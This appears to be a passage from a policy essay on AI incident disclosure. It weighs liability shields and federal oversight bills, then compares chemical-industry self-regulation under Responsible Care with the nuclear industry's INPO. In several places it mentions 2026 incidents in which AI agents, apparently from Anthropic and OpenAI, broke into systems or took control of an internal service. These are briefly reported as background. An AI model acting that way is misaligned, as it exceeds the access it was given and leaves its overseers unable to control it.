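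This bill comes closest of the three liability shields to giving developers immunity in exchange for disclosing failures. But it requires them to disclose weaknesses in the product, which they could do without saying who had been hurt. The bill is not known to have progressed since its introduction, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Illinois's SB 3444

Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements, although Europe does not offer this protection.

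Wired reported in the spring of 2026 that OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill to release AI developers from liability for disasters, and that Anthropic opposed it. The bill is not known to have passed either chamber. Illinois lawmakers instead passed SB 315 in May, with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). SB 315 requires audits of developers.

| | SB 813, California | RISE Act, federal | SB 3444, Illinois |
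|---|---|---|---|
| What a company does | Passes a voluntary audit | Publishes documents and keeps them up to date | Publishes a protocol and a report |
| What it gains | Evidence that may help its defence | Immunity for errors when professionals use its AI | Immunity for very large harms |
| Conduct excluded | No immunity to exclude it from | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, misrepresentation | Intentional or reckless harm |
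| Must it report incidents? | No | No, but it must publish new ways of failing | No |
| Outcome | Law | Pending | Not known to have passed |

### Federal bills that would add oversight

Three newer proposals in Congress would increase federal oversight instead. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the news site Transformer compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act (unrelated to the SAFE exchange). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but would leave stronger state laws in place, including any stronger reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois.

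The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits the break-ins of 2026 well. Victims could then spend less time arguing about whether software can commit a wrong. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn of an incident without waiting for a report. Wider liability alone would encourage silence because it gives companies more to lose by disclosing incidents, but the combination could work because resident evaluators make concealment much harder. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

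Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator found that a developer had hidden an incident, it could refuse approval or delay it for a long time, which could cost the developer far more than a $1 million fine. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three is known to offer immunity to companies that report incidents.

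### Do shields bring hidden failures to light?

Supporters of liability protection say that it lets a company admit a failure without inviting a ruinous lawsuit. This argument is sound for a shield that a company earns by disclosing an incident. In the invented example used earlier, a company without such a shield is better off disclosing only if the chance of exposure is at least 0.56. The shield lowers that threshold to 0.19. But the bills above mostly reward things other than incident disclosure. Under SB 3444, a company could publish every required document, hide an incident and keep its immunity, unless a court decided that hiding it was reckless.

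SB 3444 fits the argument especially badly because a developer could hardly hide an accident that killed 100 people, so a liability shield would do little to encourage disclosure. The bill would have left companies fully liable for accidents that killed fewer people. It also would not have covered smaller cases, such as the unnoticed break-ins by Anthropic's models, where protection could do more to encourage disclosure.

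Liability may also do less to prevent such disasters than critics of the bill assume. A $10 billion claim is no worse for a start-up with $200 million than a claim just above $200 million, because either would bankrupt it. Liability is a real threat to Google or Microsoft, which could pay a claim of several billion dollars. SB 3444 would therefore have weakened the incentive to prevent disasters most among the companies that could afford to compensate victims.

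The summer's disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that developers do not always need a liability shield to disclose incidents. However, those disclosures came before the California lawsuit, which may make other developers more reluctant to disclose.

### Do they reward paperwork?

Critics are right that publishing a protocol is much easier than following a good one. SB 3444 required documents and would have made an injured person prove recklessness, which usually means that a company knew of a serious risk and chose to ignore it. Negligence, the ordinary basis for such a claim, requires only a failure to take reasonable care.

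The difference would have mattered in the 2026 cases if the harm had been large enough. Anthropic and its contractor left an internet connection open through a misunderstanding, which might be negligent but is hard to call reckless. OpenAI resumed testing two days after its responders found that agents had gained control of an internal service. A plaintiff could argue that this was reckless, but OpenAI would reply that its staff had not understood the danger. An exclusion for recklessness therefore gives a company some reason to avoid learning about dangers.

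Documentation requirements can still help if somebody checks the documents. SB 813 relies on an outside auditor, and the RISE Act would withdraw immunity if an omission caused harm. Both conditions are more demanding than posting a document on a website. But neither would prevent a developer from passing an audit and later concealing a security breach, so a liability shield meant to encourage disclosure should require the developer to disclose the incident.

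### Protecting the report but not the conduct

A compromise would bar the use of a company's report as evidence in court but still let victims sue over the incident. The 2022 federal law on cyber incidents already does this for reports to CISA.

The earlier figures give a rough estimate of how this affects victims. An incident costs the company 50 if it becomes public, including 30 for private lawsuits. If the company had hidden the incident, it pays another 30. This example assumes that victims receive all of the lawsuit money, and that protecting the report reduces that amount from 30 to 20 because the case becomes harder to prove. Each cell of the table shows what the company would do and what victims could expect to receive.

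| Chance that a hidden incident emerges | No protection | Report protected | Company immune if it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Hides it; 9 | Hides it; 9 | Discloses; 0 |
| 50% | Hides it; 15 | Discloses; 20 | Discloses; 0 |
| 80% | Discloses; 30 | Discloses; 20 | Discloses; 0 |

Critics are therefore right that full immunity always leaves victims without compensation. But when the chance of exposure is 50%, victims do better if the law protects the report, because they receive 20 for certain instead of a 50% chance of 30. At 80%, the protection reduces their compensation and reveals nothing new, since the company would have disclosed anyway. At 30%, the company discloses only if it has full immunity. Victims then receive no money, but they can change their passwords and other developers can learn from the mistake.

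The numbers are invented, and protecting the report might reduce compensation by much less than a third. Experience with air crashes suggests that people can still bring substantial claims when a report is protected. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits for damages, yet families still sue airlines and use the factual evidence that investigators collect.

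Hospitals offer a closer comparison because they report on themselves. A 2005 federal law protects analyses that they voluntarily send to approved patient safety organisations, but not the patient's medical records. In 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that this protection did not cover incident reports that state law already required. Similarly, a federal privilege for reports to SAFE could protect a developer's voluntary report from plaintiffs but not its SB 53 report on the same event. The developer would then write both reports with plaintiffs in mind.

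Congress could also reduce the damages that a company owes beyond compensation if it discloses an incident. Since 2004, the first company to confess to its role in a price-fixing cartel has owed only the actual damage from its own sales, instead of triple damages for the whole cartel, if it helps the victims' lawyers. A similar rule for AI could spare companies that promptly report an incident from punitive damages, while still requiring them to compensate victims. The benefit would usually be small, because courts award punitive damages only for serious misconduct.

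A company should get any such protection only if it tells the victim, because a victim who does not know about the break-in cannot use a legal right to sue. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's reporting rules require companies to tell victims.

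## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear power industries

The AI schemes are too new for anyone to have measured their effects properly, but there are decades of evidence on two older schemes. American chemical companies set up Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Only some chemical companies joined Responsible Care, so researchers can compare members with non-members. Every nuclear operator joined INPO, which probably made it more effective but makes its effect much harder to measure.

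### Responsible Care's codes

The leak at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the main early study of the industry's Responsible Care programme. Polls also showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A careful company could therefore lose the public's trust because a competitor was careless.

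In October 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered what companies should manage but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper.

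Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the lack of punishment, because companies that jointly punish a competitor risk a lawsuit.

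The programme might still have worked through informal pressure. Chief executives would dislike admitting slow progress to their peers, staff might come to share the programme's values, and companies could copy methods that had worked elsewhere. King and Lenox wanted to know whether such pressure was enough.

### Free riding and adverse selection

Chemical companies can free ride on efforts to improve their industry's reputation, because a better reputation benefits all of them, including those that did nothing to improve it. Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, points out that companies can also benefit from an association's lobbying without joining.

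Suppose a clean-up costs one company 4 and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 10 to all companies together. A company with a tenth of the industry gains only 1, so it would rather leave the work to others. A company with half the industry gains 5 and will clean up even if nobody else does. Membership in 1990 fits this logic, since King and Lenox found that members were usually larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than non-members. (To measure how well known the companies were, they asked business students which names and brands they recognised.)

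Members also polluted more than non-members with similar plants, and they tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry. Adverse selection predicts this, because a company with a poor record is more likely to face lawsuits, inspections and protests, and so gains more from a membership that makes it look responsible. Outsiders learn little from membership if nobody checks what members do, as with signatures on the White House accord. But companies that joined after 1990 resembled existing members, so the dirtiest companies did not rush to join then. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were if they reported their emissions more carefully.

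*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses adverse selection, free riding and moral hazard (the risk that a company makes less effort once membership protects it).

Membership seems to have brought some protection from regulators too. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) found that members had fewer planned inspections by the federal workplace-safety agency, and possibly more lenient ones. Unlike all other inspections, planned ones are not triggered by a plant's current performance, so members may have received this relief just for belonging. A company could therefore join for that benefit without intending to change anything at its plants.

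### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the federal government. King and Lenox used these reports for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. 130 of these companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and these members owned about a third of the plants.

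The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

Members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about a tenth of the normal spread in companies' yearly changes. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. They therefore warned against firmly concluding that the programme had slowed its members down. They were more confident that it had not speeded them up.

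The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After the programme began, the average yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. The programme may have helped mainly by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. Alternatively, members may have had fewer easy cuts left to make, if their careful reporting had initially made them look dirtier than they were.

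Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove the effect of companies choosing whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it must do some of the work anyway, but the pressure does not directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana.

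On this basis they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of cuts.

The exact figure depends heavily on the method. The main estimates in an earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* showed no significant effect on pollution per employee, and only some calculations showed an increase, of 7 to 9%. That version also criticises the data King and Lenox used to estimate changes in plant size, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. But none of these studies found that members on average cut their pollution more than comparable non-members.

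### Why accidents may have fallen

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. They counted only accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

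In the raw figures, member plants had accidents more often than other plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants. The estimated benefit depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the programme. According to a statistical model, members' plants were so dangerous that they would have had 4.31 accidents per 100.

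The 69.3% figure is probably too high. It was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use. The same method also implies that membership prevented 5.75 accidents per 100 plants when counting only leaks, fires, explosions and accidents linked to code violations. That is more than the reduction it implies for all accidents, which would be possible only if other accidents had risen sharply, and member plants had very few others.

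A second method, which compares member plants with similar non-members, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. At $26 million of property damage per accident, even this would save the 1,037 member plants about $180 million a year.

A plant can release more waste in its daily operations while becoming less likely to explode, so members could have polluted more and still had fewer accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by comparing the costs and savings of each improvement. An accident can lead to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can make one less likely by paying closer attention to safety. Workers have reason to cooperate because an accident could hurt them. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment or a new production process, and several of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company might save nothing by releasing less.

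Responsible Care drew chief executives' attention to safety through annual reports they had to sign and regional meetings where executives of leading companies put pressure on companies that had fallen behind. This apparently prevented some accidents but did not make companies pay for cleaner factories. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to government regulation, which affects how much a company gains by keeping its promises.

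### What outside certification changed

The association redesigned the programme in 2002. Quality Digest reports that the main changes included compulsory certification by outside auditors, at both headquarters and individual plants, and publication of each company's performance data. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System*, a national accreditation body now oversees the auditors, and members must pass their audits on a fixed schedule.

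In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that the industry resisted his findings at first but then responded constructively by changing the programme's leadership and setting up a system to discipline and help companies that did not comply. He thought the changes were having a positive effect, because members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

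Later studies were less encouraging. Certification became compulsory in 2005, so researchers could compare how members and non-members changed after that date. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

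The accident result is weaker evidence against certification, because serious accidents are so rare that a moderate improvement would be hard to detect. Emissions vary every year, so a large effect should have been easier to see. Certification may not have had a large effect on emissions because auditors certify a company's management system. They check whether the company sets goals and follows its own procedures, but the certificate does not require emissions below any particular level.

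The programme has kept its members' support. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24% fall in the most serious category of process accidents since 2017. The association does not compare its members with other companies, so the fall may have little to do with the programme. Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026) reports that Canada's chemical association agreed in February 2026 to make the American certification model the only one its members can use.

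Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank once the programme existed. Members may therefore have gained credibility without cleaning up any faster than their competitors. King and Lenox had explained that a chemical company that pollutes suffers mainly if the public blames it, so its trade association can try to change public opinion instead of reducing pollution. Fishermen who agree to catch less, by contrast, benefit only if they keep the agreement, because the benefit is having more fish later.

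### Why nuclear operators joined INPO

A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The accident released little radiation but turned much of the public against nuclear power, and nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of what followed, takes its title from the operators' situation. A second serious accident at any plant might have led the government to close them all, so even a well-run company depended on the competence of the worst one.

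Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, puts more weight on insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the responsible operator's insurance covers, all the other operators must contribute. He calls this a "suicide pact". In 1979, however, an operator owed at most $5 million per reactor for an accident at someone else's plant, far less than it would lose if the government closed its own. Congress has since raised the maximum to more than $150 million, so shared liability better explains why operators support INPO today than why they founded it.

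Insurance also makes it hard for a plant to leave INPO. Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, and the operators' mutual insurer reportedly considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A poor inspection rating can therefore raise an operator's premiums, even though INPO cannot issue fines.

### Inspections, ratings and the regulator

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant. The team, which includes experienced staff on loan from other operators, watches people work, interviews them and looks for weaknesses that a check against the regulations might miss. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. The ratings are confidential, but INPO shows the chief executives of all the operators how the plants compare. A chief executive with a badly run plant therefore has to face peers whose own businesses depend on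 its improvement.

If this pressure fails, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and report that INPO had twice given it an assessment of a plant. The NRC then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

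The regulator can also put pressure on INPO. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the company's management in a letter to its leaders, and the chief executive and the president left in 1988.

### Evidence that nuclear safety improved

American reactors have performed much better since INPO began. They produced about 60% of their maximum output in the early 1980s and now produce more than 90%. A typical reactor once had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and most now have none. Workers also receive far less radiation. These figures are consistent with Rees's view that INPO is highly successful.

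The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and placed more inspectors at the plants. Over the same period, owners closed some of the weaker reactors and sold others to companies that specialised in running them. From the 1990s, changes in the electricity market let many owners keep more of the profit from a reactor that ran without interruption, which gave them another reason to avoid breakdowns.

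Every US nuclear plant operator belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot separate its effect from these changes by comparing members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that almost all the companies in a concentrated industry typically join such a programme at about the same time, which makes its effects difficult to identify.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressurised water. The corrosion had developed over several years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

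### The Critical Mass ruling

INPO also collects information about equipment failures and other significant events, analyses it and sends reports to its members. This is the part of its work closest to SAFE. The reports are useful only if plant staff give candid accounts. INPO gives copies to the NRC on condition that the agency does not pass them on without INPO's consent.

In 1984 a campaign group called the Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act for some of these reports, specifically analyses of events rather than ratings of individual plants. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), a lower court twice ruled for the NRC, and appeal judges twice sent the case back for more evidence that releasing the reports would do harm. The full appeals court then ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. Ruth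 Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the dissent.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), the majority held that information a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company would not normally make it public. A stricter test still applied to information that companies had to provide, which an agency could withhold only if its release was likely to make such information harder to obtain in future or to cause the company substantial competitive harm. INPO benefited from the easier test because it had volunteered its reports, even though the NRC generally had the power to demand such information.

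The Supreme Court replaced this approach in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about how much shops received in food-stamp payments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that commercial information now counts as confidential at least when the company keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of secrecy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. It also saw no good reason to define "confidential" differently for voluntary and compulsory reports, so companies no longer have to show competitive harm for either kind.

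The Congressional Research Service (2019) thought the new test might make some companies more willing to share information with the government. A 2016 amendment to the Act may limit this effect, because it lets an agency withhold a record under most exemptions only if the agency reasonably foresees harm from releasing it.

INPO's reports would probably still be exempt from public-records requests. A SAFE report that an AI developer gave a federal agency in confidence might also be exempt, provided the developer had not published the same facts. The exemption would not protect the report from regulators or plaintiffs.

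### Differences between the two schemes

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Some chemical companies | Every US nuclear operator |
| Who checks performance | The company itself | INPO's teams, with staff from other operators |
| What a poor performer risks | Embarrassment and, in theory, expulsion | A poor rating, higher insurance costs and referral to the NRC |
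| Regulator's role | Enforced the law but not the codes | Can inspect or close a plant after INPO raises a concern |
| Competition between members | Strong in many products | Limited when INPO began |
| Evidence on performance | Pollution no better than at non-members; probably fewer accidents | Large improvement, but no non-members to compare |

Companies in each industry had a shared reputation to protect, so that alone cannot explain why INPO seems to have been stricter. Nuclear operators faced a more severe threat. A chemical company feared tougher laws and a hostile public after another Bhopal, whereas a nuclear operator could lose the use of a plant worth billions of dollars.

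Limited competition probably also made cooperation easier. In 1979 most nuclear operators were electricity companies with a monopoly in their own area, and regulators usually let them recover reasonable costs from customers. They did not lose business by helping a struggling plant in another state. Chemical companies often sell to the same customers, so a member that pays for cleaner production may lose sales to one that only signs the codes. The leading AI developers are in a similar position because they compete for the same users and staff.

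King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but have no stake in the result. A government agency or an independent certifier could do this, and so could journalists and campaigners if they had good data. Later results from Responsible Care suggest that an independent certifier is not enough if the standard it applies is weak.

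Outsiders also need information that does not depend on membership. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because federal law required large plants in both groups to publicly report their toxic emissions. AI developers have no similar duty to publish their incidents, and the state laws that require reports keep them confidential. If SAFE began now, researchers could not tell whether its members had fewer break-ins than non-members.
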